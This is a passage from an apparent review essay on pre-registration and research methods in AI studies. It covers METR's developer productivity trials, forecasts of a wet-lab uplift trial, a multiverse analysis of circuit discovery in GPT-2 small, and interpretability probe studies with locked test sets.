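Outside forecasts also suggest that the low success rate was a surprise. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports a median forecast of 12% success without AI and 27% with it. If those had been the true rates, the trial would have had about a three in four chance of a significant result.

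The forecasts also make the null result easier to interpret. The trial estimated AI's relative effect imprecisely. Its 95% interval for the primary outcome ran from a three-quarters cut in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase. It estimated the absolute difference between the groups fairly precisely, at somewhere between 9.9 percentage points in favour of the internet group and 6.9 points in favour of the AI group. The forecasters had expected a gap of about 15 points, well outside that range. The trial therefore gave good evidence against an effect as large as they expected, but hardly any about whether AI doubled a small chance of success.

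Virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%, while superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%. Parry and colleagues warn that the groups are small and the differences between them noisy. They had also asked the forecasters to estimate the risk of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, and asked again three months later, after the results were out. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A null result that changes informed people's estimates is more valuable than one everybody expected, and the investigator writing for METR calls the registered predictions "a very useful reference point".

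Even so, the result is specific to the models available at the time. Participants received new models as companies released them, so the treatment changed during the trial. Kelly and colleagues advise fixing the model version for this reason, although a trial that did so would have been testing older models by its final weeks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the 2025 models had often given wrong advice, while 2026 models were more accurate. A pre-registered result can therefore go out of date within months.

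### Timing software developers

METR's trials show how a measure can go out of date. The first, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), studied 16 experienced developers who maintain large open-source projects. The developers listed real tasks they intended to do, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, task by task, whether AI was allowed. The outcome was the time the developer spent on each task, including any changes reviewers requested.

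Earlier trials had counted lines of code or submitted changes, and AI can raise both without getting more work done, for instance by writing wordier code. Becker and colleagues fixed the list of tasks before anyone knew which ones would be done with AI, so a developer could not split one job into three and appear three times as productive. A developer could still do a more elaborate version of a task when AI was allowed, and some said they had.

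Across 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists and machine learning experts had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. Becker and colleagues collected the developers' predictions before assigning the tasks, so the developers could not claim afterwards that they had expected the slowdown.

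The size of the slowdown depended on the analysis. A plain comparison of average times gave 34%, but the tasks assigned to AI were slightly harder, judging by the developers' own predictions. The main analysis adjusted for this and gave 19%. Other reasonable methods also showed a slowdown, and extreme assumptions about missing data gave figures between 14% and 23%. The existence of a slowdown was therefore more certain than its size. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found support for five, but cautioned that the study was too small to test them properly.

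Fixing the measure still left an important choice about how to describe the result. METR (2025) considered whether to say that AI had slowed the developers down or to emphasise only the gap between the expected and actual effects. Both descriptions were accurate, but readers of the second might not have learned that the effect was negative.

### When developers would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with the same basic design, to track how the effect changed as the tools improved. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues announced in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the data no longer gave a reliable signal.

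The trial required developers to do about half their tasks without AI, and by late 2025 many were unwilling. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR that they held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20 hours.

A trial underestimates the time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks on which it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks, each of which takes two hours without AI. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to half an hour each. Using AI on everything reduces the total from 20 hours to 14, a saving of 30%. If the developer withholds those four tasks, the trial includes only the other six and measures no saving.

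The time records had also become harder to interpret. In early 2025 developers usually worked on a task alongside an AI tool. By late 2025 some were starting an AI agent on one task and doing something else while it ran. An hour spent that way could count towards both tasks, or mostly towards neither, depending on how the developer filled in the form.

The tools had changed how people worked, so "time to complete a task" no longer measured what it was designed to measure in the second trial, although its definition had not changed. This was not metric drift, because nobody changed the measure to suit the results, or Goodhart's law, because nobody was trying to push the number up. A registration could not have prevented the problem, and a team that followed its plan exactly would have reported a precise-looking estimate of the wrong quantity.

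METR (2026) published the raw results anyway. Developers from the first study took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR said both figures probably understate the benefit. It also reported that it had cut the developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made them less willing to work without AI. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, describes posts that presented the 18% as METR's new finding, although METR had said its data could not support one.

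One objection is that METR decided the measure was broken after seeing the results. Its researchers believed that AI was now speeding developers up considerably, but the trial showed a modest and uncertain gain. Pre-registration is meant to expose decisions to set aside a result because it looks too small. METR's reasons do hold up fairly well, because they rest mainly on who refused to take part and which tasks were missing, and these would be problems whatever the estimate. The belief that the true gain is larger has weaker support. It relies partly on what developers told METR, and the first trial had shown that developers can be wrong even about whether AI is helping them. METR could have removed most of the doubt by registering in advance how many refusals or withheld tasks would make the data unusable.

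METR's announcement listed six ways to continue, each with its own weakness. For example, randomly assigning developers, rather than tasks, to AI or no AI would stop developers from withholding particular tasks, but even more of them would refuse to join, and the trial would have less statistical power. Giving everyone the same task would prevent selective submission but sacrifice realism, the main strength of the original design.

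*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot, run in November 2026, that used a version of the fixed-task design. Everyone had eight hours to make the same program run faster, and METR randomly assigned each person one of two AI models. Nobody had to work without AI, so this design avoids developers' main reason for refusing. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older one, Opus 4.6, achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This speed-up and the 19% slowdown of 2025 cannot be used together to measure how much AI has improved, because the two studies used different tasks, outcomes and comparisons. METR can now measure how much more one model helps people than another, but the pilot does not show how much faster people work with either model than without AI.

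## How far a circuit finding moves with the analyst's choices

METR's trials took months and would have been hard to rerun with another design to see whether the answer changed. Interpretability researchers study a fixed model on a computer, so they can easily repeat an analysis with one setting changed. This lets them run the alternatives and count how often the results agree, as Mahale did in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) for circuits in a language model.

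### From a whole model to a circuit

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers. Each layer contains 12 attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information held at each word. Every component adds its output to a running total, which later components take as input. A researcher can draw the model as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge from each component to every later one that can use its output. A circuit is a part of this graph that accounts for one behaviour. Circuit discovery is the search for that part, either by hand or with software that estimates how much each edge matters.

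Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Anna and Paul sat down to lunch, Paul passed the salt to". The correct completion is "Anna", the indirect object, and the model gives the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one in 99.3% of such sentences. They traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads. Roughly, some heads detect that a name has appeared twice, others reduce attention to that name, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output.

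Wang and colleagues checked this account by ablation, which means disabling part of a model to see how its answers change. If the 26 heads are enough to perform the task, the model should still succeed with the other heads disabled. Replacing a disabled head's output with zeros can disturb later components that rely on its usual average, so they instead used the head's average output over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This average preserves information about the sentence's grammar but not about which name is repeated.

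The model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next word. The logit difference is the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 for the full model, and the circuit alone came within 0.46 of that, preserving 87% of the effect. Researchers call this kind of measure faithfulness.

A high faithfulness score doesn't show that the explanation is complete. When Wang and colleagues disabled the heads that copy the name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. They therefore added a stricter test of whether the circuit and the full model still behave alike when the same heads are removed from both. They reported that their circuit failed, because a targeted search found sets of heads for which the two differed by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the whole original effect.

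### The same circuit, scored again

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, rescored the same circuit with other reasonable forms of ablation. For example, they disabled edges instead of whole heads, or replaced a head's output with its output on one altered sentence instead of an average. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Others gave scores below 0%, meaning it favoured the wrong name. Miller and colleagues also found that no two of seven earlier studies had used the same method.

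Faithfulness scores even depend on whether the analyst averages before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 2 and 3. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.5 out of 3, or 83%. Dividing for each sentence first gives 200% and 60%, which average 130%. A team that registered only "faithfulness of at least 85%" could pass or fail the same circuit by choosing between these calculations.

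No ablation method is correct in general, because the method partly determines which question the experiment answers. Suppose a model has to complete a sentence with the right name. If researchers set everything outside the circuit to zero, the circuit must include whatever tells the model that a name should come next. If they instead replace those activations with their average over similar sentences, the averages supply that information, and the circuit only has to pick the right name. In tiny models compiled from known programs, Miller and colleagues found that whether an edge belonged to the "true" circuit depended on the ablation method. They recommended that researchers describe their procedure precisely and decide which task they expect the circuit to perform.

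### 15,840 analyses of one behaviour

Mahale's question came from regulation. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation that covers the system's general logic, and a circuit is an obvious candidate for evidence of that logic. An auditor could rely on the circuit only if a second competent analyst, using the same tool on the same model, would reach a compatible result.

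To test this, Mahale ran a multiverse analysis of circuit discovery on GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task. It crossed seven choices, with every option taken from published work:

- the objective that the search uses to judge which edges matter (seven options)
- the form of ablation (seven)
- the kind of altered sentence that supplies replacement values (four, though two forms of ablation don't use one)
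- the measure of how good a circuit is (four)
- the threshold on that measure, which determines how many edges the circuit keeps (three)
- the wording of the prompts (two)
- the random seed, which selects the prompts (five)

This gives 18,480 analyses. Every analysis that used one of the objectives crashed because of an error in the software library that Miller and colleagues had released. Mahale did not fix the error, since the library was part of what the study tested, and 15,840 analyses remained. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of these, which left 7,561.

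A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a provider might file. The main version gave the layers where the behaviour mostly arose (early, middle or late) and described the circuit as sparse, moderate or distributed (spread over many components). Mahale registered this program with the analysis plan and, before the main run, drafted two abstracts, one for each possible direction of the results.

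The main measure was the flip rate, the probability that two different analyses, picked at random, give different statements. If $N$ analyses produce several statements, and $n_c$ of the analyses produce statement $c$, the flip rate is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

Suppose that of ten analyses, five give the answer "early layers", three "late layers" and two "middle layers". The ten analyses form 45 pairs. Of these, 14 agree (10 on early, 3 on late and 1 on middle) and 31 disagree, so the flip rate is 31/45, or 69%. If nine of the ten analyses had agreed, the flip rate would have been exactly 20%, the level Mahale registered as the limit for calling the evidence unstable.

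The actual flip rate was 73.2%, with a 95% interval from 72.5% to 73.8%. The interval describes uncertainty only within this grid of analyses, not across other models or tasks. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the analyses. The next most common, "late layers, sparse", came from 28.5%, and Mahale regards it as contradicting the first. Even the simplest statement tested, which had only two possible answers, flipped on 39.5% of pairs.

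### What fixing one choice removes

Mahale then calculated how often two analyses would disagree if they shared one of the seven choices and could differ on the rest.

| Choice that both analyses share | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Measure of circuit quality | 59.4% |
| Form of ablation | 70.1% |
| Search objective | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Kind of altered sentence | 70.9% |
| Wording of prompts | 72.3% |
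| Random seed | 73.1% |

The choice of measure matters most, which supports the usual advice to name it in advance. But if every analyst had registered the same measure, two of them would still disagree more often than not. The 59.4% figure also mostly reflects one measure, comprehensiveness, which in research on explanations means how far performance drops when the part credited with it is removed. Comprehensiveness almost always yielded a circuit, while the other three measures rejected between 63% and 78% of analyses, so about 77% of the pairs with the same measure used comprehensiveness.

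The small effect of the seed means that the other choices produce disagreement whether or not the prompts are the same. The choice of prompts can still change the circuit. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that a leading discovery method returns a different circuit when researchers draw a new batch of prompts from the same source or rephrase the existing ones. It attributes the effect of rephrasing to the model, which tends to use different circuits for different sentence templates.

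Pre-registration would stop an analyst from looking through the 7,561 statements and reporting a convenient one, but the registered statement could still be atypical. If two honest analysts each registered one path through this grid at random, and both obtained a circuit, they would report different statements about three times in four. A reader of only one report would not see the disagreement. Registering a whole multiverse, as Mahale did, sets the analysis in advance and shows how much the result depends on the analyst's choices, but it takes a lot of compute for larger models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used about 736 hours of GPU time to extract just 75 circuits from models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

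Much of the disagreement came from circuit size, which resulted from the analyst's choice of measure, threshold and form of ablation. Of the 7,561 circuits, 2,492 had 10 edges and 2,067 had 10,000. When Mahale dropped size from the statement, so that it named only the layers, the flip rate fell to 57.3%. Also comparing only circuits with the same number of edges lowered it to 27.1%, still above the registered limit of 20%.

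That last figure averages over circuit sizes with very different results. All the circuits with 5,000 or more edges led to the same statement, probably because circuits that large touch nearly every component. At every size up to 2,000 edges, the full statement changed in 34% to 58% of pairs.

### A registered comparison that pointed the wrong way

Mahale also registered a comparison with chance. For each discovered circuit, the study drew a random circuit with the same number of edges from the model's 32,491 and passed it through the same program. The registered hypothesis was that discovered and random circuits would flip equally often, but discovered circuits flipped on 73.2% of pairs and random ones on 67.7%, and the two intervals did not overlap. Taken at face value, the search gave less consistent explanations than choosing edges at random.

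When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the order reversed, with 27.5% agreement for discovered circuits and 42.3% for random ones. A random circuit of 1,000 edges or more touches all 156 heads and MLPs, so it always produces the same statement. About 45% of the circuits were that large, so much of the random group's agreement was automatic.

In the corrected comparison, discovered circuits were more stable than random ones at every size up to 200 edges, but less stable between 500 and 2,000 edges. Pairs of ten-edge circuits make up more than half of all same-size pairs and dominate the average, so the finding that discovered circuits are more stable than random ones is about small circuits. For larger circuits, the comparison mostly reflects how little the statement can vary once a random circuit touches everything.

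Mahale reported that the registered hypothesis had failed, declined to present the direction of the difference as a finding, and printed the results for each size next to it. The paper opens with a list of conclusions readers should not draw, and Mahale admits having believed two of them before breaking the results down by size.

Another registered test had the same weakness. To pass, the statements had to disagree more often than the circuits' actual answers did, by at least 10 percentage points. The pooled margin was 33 points, so the test passed, but the margin was below 10 at six of the ten circuit sizes. Mahale reported both results and explained that the pooled one had been registered but would mislead on its own. An analyst who reported only the registered results would have published two misleading comparisons.

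### Could different circuits do the same computation?

Disagreement between circuits matters less if they are interchangeable, and Makou and colleagues found evidence that they can be. They extracted circuits from five Pythia models on a task that requires copying a word from earlier in the text, varying only how common the words were. The circuits looked specialised for rare or common words, but each worked on the others' words, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers call this pattern "phantom specialization".

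Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately searched for alternative circuits by penalising overlap with those already found. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, they found two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that each chose the right name every time. The two shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges across both.

Mahale's circuits overlapped just as little, with a median of 4%. If they were still interchangeable, they should get the same sentences right and wrong. Raw agreement can't settle this, because two circuits that are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of sentences even if their errors are unrelated. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, with 0 meaning no more than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Mahale's circuits agreed on 60% of sentences, but their kappa was only 0.015, and Mahale concludes that they do not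 share one mechanism.

This answer has some support, but less than the kappa suggests. Mahale's accuracy figures run from 51% for the smallest circuits, about the same as guessing between two names, to 95% for the largest. Many of the circuits were therefore not performing the task at all, which may be why they disagree. Makou and colleagues avoided discovery methods that rank edges by gradients, the kind Mahale used, because in their larger models one such method recovered only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy. The method they preferred recovered 79% to 99% at the same circuit sizes. Mahale's largest circuits do perform the task, and they agree on 92% of sentences. Their few errors are unrelated, but that could be noise around a shared computation.

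Mahale showed that a standard tool, run with published settings, returns circuits that are not interchangeable. Researchers don't yet know whether well-performing circuits for the same task are interchangeable. Even if they are, a pre-registered claim that the behaviour arises in the early layers would be unreliable, because an equally good circuit could place it in the late layers. This is a reason to make fewer claims about location.

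The study also covers only one small model and one task, and Mahale does not predict whether the flip rate would rise or fall in larger models. A second study, on Pythia-160m, was registered but not yet run when the paper appeared in August 2026. Its plan specifies which results would count as a replication and which as a refutation.

### Rules for auditors

Mahale proposes a rule for deciding when circuit evidence is good enough to submit to a regulator. The provider lists every analysis that a competent analyst could defend, runs them all, and reports the share that produce the most common statement. A regulator who tolerates 20% disagreement would require a share of at least 80%. The 41.1% in this study is well below that. Under this rule, the regulator doesn't have to decide which analysis is correct, but the provider has a reason to keep the list short, so somebody would have to check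 that it was complete.

Others want the field to build common standards first. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) begins with two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting explanations of the same behaviour in a small network. A third paper later found that both were partly right but that differences in method had made them impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, failed attempts and criticisms, and draw guidelines from them. Auditors could then check whether a hypothesis was registered or came after the results, and how far a conclusion depends on the form of ablation. To avoid stifling a young field, the guidelines would be minimal and open to revision. The platform is still a proposal, and it would depend on researchers volunteering their time.

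Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, focus on the assumptions behind causal claims. A researcher who disables some heads and sees performance fall may conclude that those heads cause the behaviour, but that follows only if, for example, disabling them did not activate a dormant backup route. Lin and Liu ask researchers who make causal claims to say so in the abstract, name the method that supports the claim, list its assumptions, test or stress at least one of them, and explain how the conclusions would change if key assumptions failed. In an audit of ten papers, they found none with a section on these assumptions. They report the same for a larger set of 30, but the people coding that set worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which would be unlikely to show whether the main text had such a section. The ten papers are better evidence, though Lin and Liu picked them by hand.

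A pre-registered list of analysis choices will miss any that nobody recognises as choices. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, asked whether two versions of a model trained on simple proofs relied on the same attention heads. The overlap between the ten highest-scoring heads in each was 0.666, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical sets). But many heads had tied scores, and the program broke ties in numerical order, which favoured the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028. They recommend that researchers report their tie-breaking rule, along with the extraction method, the threshold and a random baseline.

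Some researchers already register their plans and label what they add later. For *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026), a study of a different type of language model called Mamba-2, the team registered its grid of interventions and main predictions. It filed two further experiments as dated amendments before running them and marked later controls as post hoc. The team also repeated 102 of its tests on a second collection of text and reported that one pattern was specific to the first.

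### Registering a narrower claim

A claim can also be worded so that finding another circuit doesn't make it false. If another set of heads does the job equally well, "these heads are the mechanism" is false, but "some set of at most three heads is enough" is still true. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, registered claims of this narrower kind for seven language models of up to 7.6 billion parameters. Each claim specified a number of heads and the success rate, such as 90%, that they had to exceed when transplanted from one prompt to another. The team also registered how many trials it expected each claim to need.

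The study then ran fresh trials until the evidence met a preset standard, designed so that a false claim would pass no more than 5% of the time. Of 223 claims, 220 passed, and 89% of those needed a number of trials within their registered range. The study also tested the common practice of estimating success on one batch of prompts and basing the claim directly on that estimate. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, this practice accepted it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

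These results show that claims about a model's internals can pass a strict registered test, in models much larger than GPT-2 small. But each claim holds for one kind of intervention and one source of prompts, and He and colleagues did not measure how many would still pass under the other forms of ablation that Mahale varied. The narrower claims are also less informative. An auditor who knows that a particular set of three heads is enough to carry an answer still doesn't know what those heads compute, or whether the model would rely on them on a different kind of sentence.

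## What three interpretability studies did when a fixed test failed

Nearly all the claims that He and colleagues registered passed, so their study shows little about how researchers handle a failure. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretability can help to evaluate models only if its claims are falsifiable, meaning that a test could prove them wrong. Setting a threshold in advance makes this possible, but the researcher still has to decide whether a failed test means that the claim is false or that the instrument is faulty. A researcher who replaces the instrument may be correcting a mistake or looking for a test that the claim will pass, and readers often can't tell which. Three studies from 2026 describe their failures in enough detail for readers to judge.

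### Four thresholds for one small model

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tried to explain every part of a transformer with two layers and 104,448 parameters. The model read strings of three kinds of bracket. At each position it reported the current symbol, the number of brackets still open and whether the string had been valid so far. McCann thought that a sceptic could not tell many interpretability claims from a story fitted to noise, and therefore set four thresholds before the analysis:

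| Test | What it compares | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Output probabilities of the model and of the explanation | Average KL divergence below 0.0001 |
| Weights | Weights of the model and of the explanation | Largest mean squared error below 0.001 |
| Causal effects | Predicted and measured effects of replacing one component's output with its average | Correlation above 0.99 |
| Ablation losses | Predicted and measured rise in error when one component is disabled | Correlation above 0.99 |

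KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, with 0 meaning that they are identical. The other tests are needed because two models can give the same answers through different internal computations. The weights test has to allow for differences that don't affect what a model computes, such as the order of the neurons in a layer, so McCann first searched for the order that brought the two sets of weights closest.

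McCann had planned to write the algorithm as a program, compile it into a transformer, and use that transformer as the explanation. The compiler was unavailable, and a handwritten program might have reflected its author's idea of the task rather than what the model did. McCann instead used the trained model itself, with its arithmetic simplified and a role assigned to each part. Because this explanation contained the model's own weights, the weights test gave an error of exactly zero.

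For the behaviour test, McCann compared the model with the algorithm's correct answers, so the threshold of 0.0001 required the model to give the correct answer a probability of about 99.99% on average. The model reached about 99.98%, a divergence of 0.000174, or 1.74 times the threshold. The shortfall came mostly from counting open brackets, where the model split some probability between neighbouring counts. Its output for the current symbol would have passed if tested alone. McCann could have dropped the count from the test or raised the threshold to 0.0002, but reported a near miss. Four sibling models had larger divergences, between 1.81 and 4.40 times the threshold.

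In a forum post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann correctly reports that the explanation misses the threshold by a factor of 1.74 but wrongly says that it "passes" this test. This is a small example of how a summary can present a result as better than it was in the paper.

McCann calls this the only substantive test within a single model, because it was the only one that could fail. But the test measures how well the model learned the task, so it would have given the same result if McCann had assigned every component the wrong role.

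### A predictor that could not miss

The causal test needed a prediction of how the model's error changes when a component's output is replaced with its average. McCann had planned to use attribution patching, which takes the slope of the error at the component's current output and extends it in a straight line to the average. Across five models, the predictions correlated with the measured effects at −0.63, −0.22, −0.19, 0.11 and 0.59, and the required correlation was 0.99.

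For example, suppose the error is $(x-3)^2$, where $x$ is a component's output, and training has brought $x$ to 3, where the error is lowest. The slope there is zero, so attribution patching predicts that moving $x$ to its average of 1 will not change the error, but the error rises from 0 to 4.

McCann replaced the method with integrated gradients, which adds up the slope at many points along the way. In the example, the slope goes from 0 to −4, with an average of −2, and multiplying this by the change in $x$ of −2 gives the correct answer, 4. This always works, because of a basic rule of calculus. If $L$ is the error, $a$ the component's output and $\bar a$ its average, then

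$$L(\bar a) - L(a) = \int_0^1 \nabla L\big(a + t(\bar a - a)\big)\cdot(\bar a - a)\,dt.$$

The left side is the measured effect and the right side is the prediction. They can differ only because the computation sums a finite number of points, here 32. The correlations rose above 0.9995, and both the causal and ablation tests passed.

McCann had good reason to drop attribution patching. On Pythia-70m, a language model with about 70 million parameters, disabling any one of the six layers raised the error by 5 to 6 units, while attribution patching predicted an increase of at most 0.37. But both attribution patching and its replacement take their slopes from the model and make no use of the roles McCann had assigned. Attribution patching failed because it was a poor approximation and its replacement passed because it was nearly exact, so neither result could show whether the explanation was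 right. The threshold stayed at 0.99, but passing the test no longer meant anything. McCann calls the passes tautological and warns readers not to treat them as evidence about the mechanism.

McCann listed departures from the plan less carefully. The paper describes a change in the model's training as the project's "one deviation", but it also reports three other departures: the new predictor, the new form of explanation and a behaviour test on a tenth of the planned samples.

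### What the sibling models showed

The tests became somewhat informative again when McCann applied them to the four sibling models, because calculus does not guarantee that one model's measurements will match another's. The siblings had the same input and output weights as the first model, but their internal weights started from different random values. McCann aligned each sibling with the first model, then used the effects of ten components in the first model to predict the effects of their counterparts.

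The correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69. The weights test also failed, with errors more than 260 times the threshold even after a better search for the alignment. Three of the four siblings passed the behaviour test. In this comparison, McCann measured causal effects and ablation losses in the same way, so those two tests gave identical numbers and count as one failure. A failure here means that the account of one model does not carry over to another, though the account may still be right about the first.

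These failures conflicted with a popular measure of similarity. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that describes a model's internal values, or activations, as combinations of a few features from a long list. Its encoder detects which features are present, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from them. McCann trained an SAE on each model and compared the decoders. About 98% of features had a close match in the other models, which researchers usually take as a sign that models have learned the same features.

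McCann then used the first model's SAE on a sibling's activations. The SAE rebuilt them less accurately than guessing their average would have. After McCann applied a single rotation to the activations, which could be estimated from one batch of data, the SAE worked almost as well as it did on the first model. Across nine versions of Pythia-70m, a rotation also restored most of the SAE's accuracy.

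McCann plausibly credits the discovery to the thresholds, which made failures "sharp instead of negotiable". But the rotation idea came after the results, and part of it is puzzling. If one model's activations are a random rotation of another's, its feature directions should be rotated too, and few should match. McCann suggests that the rotation affects only the encoder, but an SAE's encoder and decoder work in the same space. The finding needs an independent check.

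The rotation did not make the original weights test pass either. McCann searched further for a combined alignment of weights and activations that would pass, but the error stayed at about 280 times the threshold. McCann notes that a new test could be designed to ignore rotations, but does not count that as a pass on the old one.

### A probe and a locked test set

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) used a probe to test whether a language model choosing between two paths holds information about the path it rejects. Each problem was a set of rules linking labelled states, with a reward at the end of each path, and the model answered only A or B.

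Sion first checked that the model could do the task, since a failed probe would mean little if the model was guessing. The first candidate got 9 of 16 problems right, below the required 70%, so Sion dropped it and eventually chose Gemma-4-31B. Sion had also planned to have the probe identify the final state of the rejected path, but in all 300 pilot problems that state had the lowest reward in the prompt, so a probe could find it by picking out the smallest number. Sion switched the target to the second state on the rejected path before recording any activations for the main study.

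The probe had to pick this state from six candidates in both members of a pair of related problems, which would happen by chance about 2.8% of the time. It also had to beat four simpler methods, one of which used only features of the text and the model's choice. For each comparison, the lower end of the 95% interval for the probe's advantage had to be above zero. If fewer than 180 pairs or 100 groups of related problems were usable, the result would be "insufficient" rather than a failure.

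Sion generated 4,800 test problems, sealed them, fixed the probe's weights and opened the test set once. Sion acknowledges that an administrator could have broken the seal, but a log records every access. The probe was right on 2.0% of 293 pairs, and the text-based method on 19.5%. Sion recorded the hypothesis as "not met" and closed it.

The result was unsurprising, because the probe had scored 3.0% on the development data, against 15.6% for the text-based method. Sion could have changed the probe or the score then, but went ahead with the registered test. Sion also did not go back to the test data afterwards, which several students in Hofman and colleagues' exercise had considered doing.

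### Was the model or the probe at fault?

Sion then started a separate investigation, using only the development data and marking everything as exploratory. Sion first checked whether the probe could read labels printed in the prompt, such as the first state on the chosen path, and it did no better than chance. The probe represented each label by a fixed vector regardless of context, so it could barely distinguish one label from another. The locked test had therefore provided very little evidence about the model.

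An improved probe, which represented each label by the model's activations as it read that label, identified the rejected state in both members of 69% of pairs. But the problems had only two states at the second step, one on each path, so a probe that recognised the chosen state could name the other by elimination. A control that did this scored 82%. Sion had already frozen a protocol for a new locked test, which the improved probe would probably have passed, but shelved it.

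Fixing the probe had exposed a fault in the task, so Sion redesigned the task too. The rejected path now splits into two continuations, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. A paired problem swaps the two but keeps the chosen path and the candidate labels the same. A probe that relies only on the labels and the chosen path has to give the same answer to both problems, so it gets one wrong.

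Sion also corrected the chance level for getting both problems right, which had been one in four. A probe that always gives opposite answers to the two problems, with no information about which is which, will get both right half the time and both wrong the other half. In simulations, such a probe passed the original test every time. Sion switched to scoring each problem separately against 50% before recording any activations for the new experiment.

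The redesigned study included positive controls, which are cases where the probe ought to succeed. The probe had to identify a state on the chosen path with at least 80% accuracy before a failure on the rejected path would count as evidence. Its accuracy on the chosen path was only 40%, so Sion classed its score of 47.9% on the rejected path as inconclusive. Sion then added 3,000 problems and chose the layer using only performance on the control, which raised accuracy on the control to 88.6%. The probe's accuracy on the rejected path was then 52.1%, with an interval from 48.0% to 55.7%.

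This is fair evidence against a strong signal of the kind this probe can read, but it does not show that the model has no representation of the rejected path. The probe scored 70.3% in another condition, where the labels' own activations could differ between paired problems. Sion decided against a new locked test because a test with 600 groups of problems would have had only about a 35% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one observed. The registered verdict is still "not met", and the cause of the failure is now better understood.

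### A status for every analysis

A failed probe can be misleading even when the task is simple. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) studied whether models compute intermediate values that they never write down, such as $a+b$ in a problem whose answer is $a+b-c$. Merin also tested digits that models only had to copy from the question. By comparing prompts that differed in a single digit, Merin detected the digit at the end of the prompt 79% to 88% of the time on average in three of four models. An ordinary probe read it only 12% to 27% of the time.

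The paper ends with a table of about 70 analyses, each with a status and an outcome. "Pre-registered" means that Merin froze the thresholds and the possible verdicts before the run. "Rule before running" marks a later idea for which Merin wrote down how to read the result before seeing it. In an exploratory analysis, the code contained a decision rule before the data came in, but there was no frozen registration. Other entries are pilots, or analyses after the fact with no rule at all. A few rows give the flavour:

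| Analysis | Status | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gain on altered maths problems | Pre-registered | Unclear: 6.4 points against 8.25 |
| Unwritten sum, first study | Pre-registered | Unclear: margin of 0.118 against 0.15 |
| Unwritten sum, second study | Pre-registered, threshold set after the first study | Passes 0.025, fails 0.15 |
| Sum compared with every other combination | Rule before running | Ranks first in one study and second in the other, which weakens the claim |
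| Why an early test failed | Exploratory | Probes could read even random functions of the inputs |

The first row concerns Ouro-1.4B, a model that can run its layers up to four times before answering. Its accuracy on a set of school maths problems rose by 16.5 points over four loops. Merin tested whether the gain would survive new names and numbers, and registered half of the original gain, 8.25 points, as the threshold. Accuracy on the changed problems rose from 2.8% to 9.2%, a gain of 6.4 points. Merin labelled the result "unclear", and the 95% interval for the gain, 3.4 to 10.0 points, includes the threshold. That label fits the evidence better than "more than tripled", which a paper without a registered threshold could truthfully have reported.

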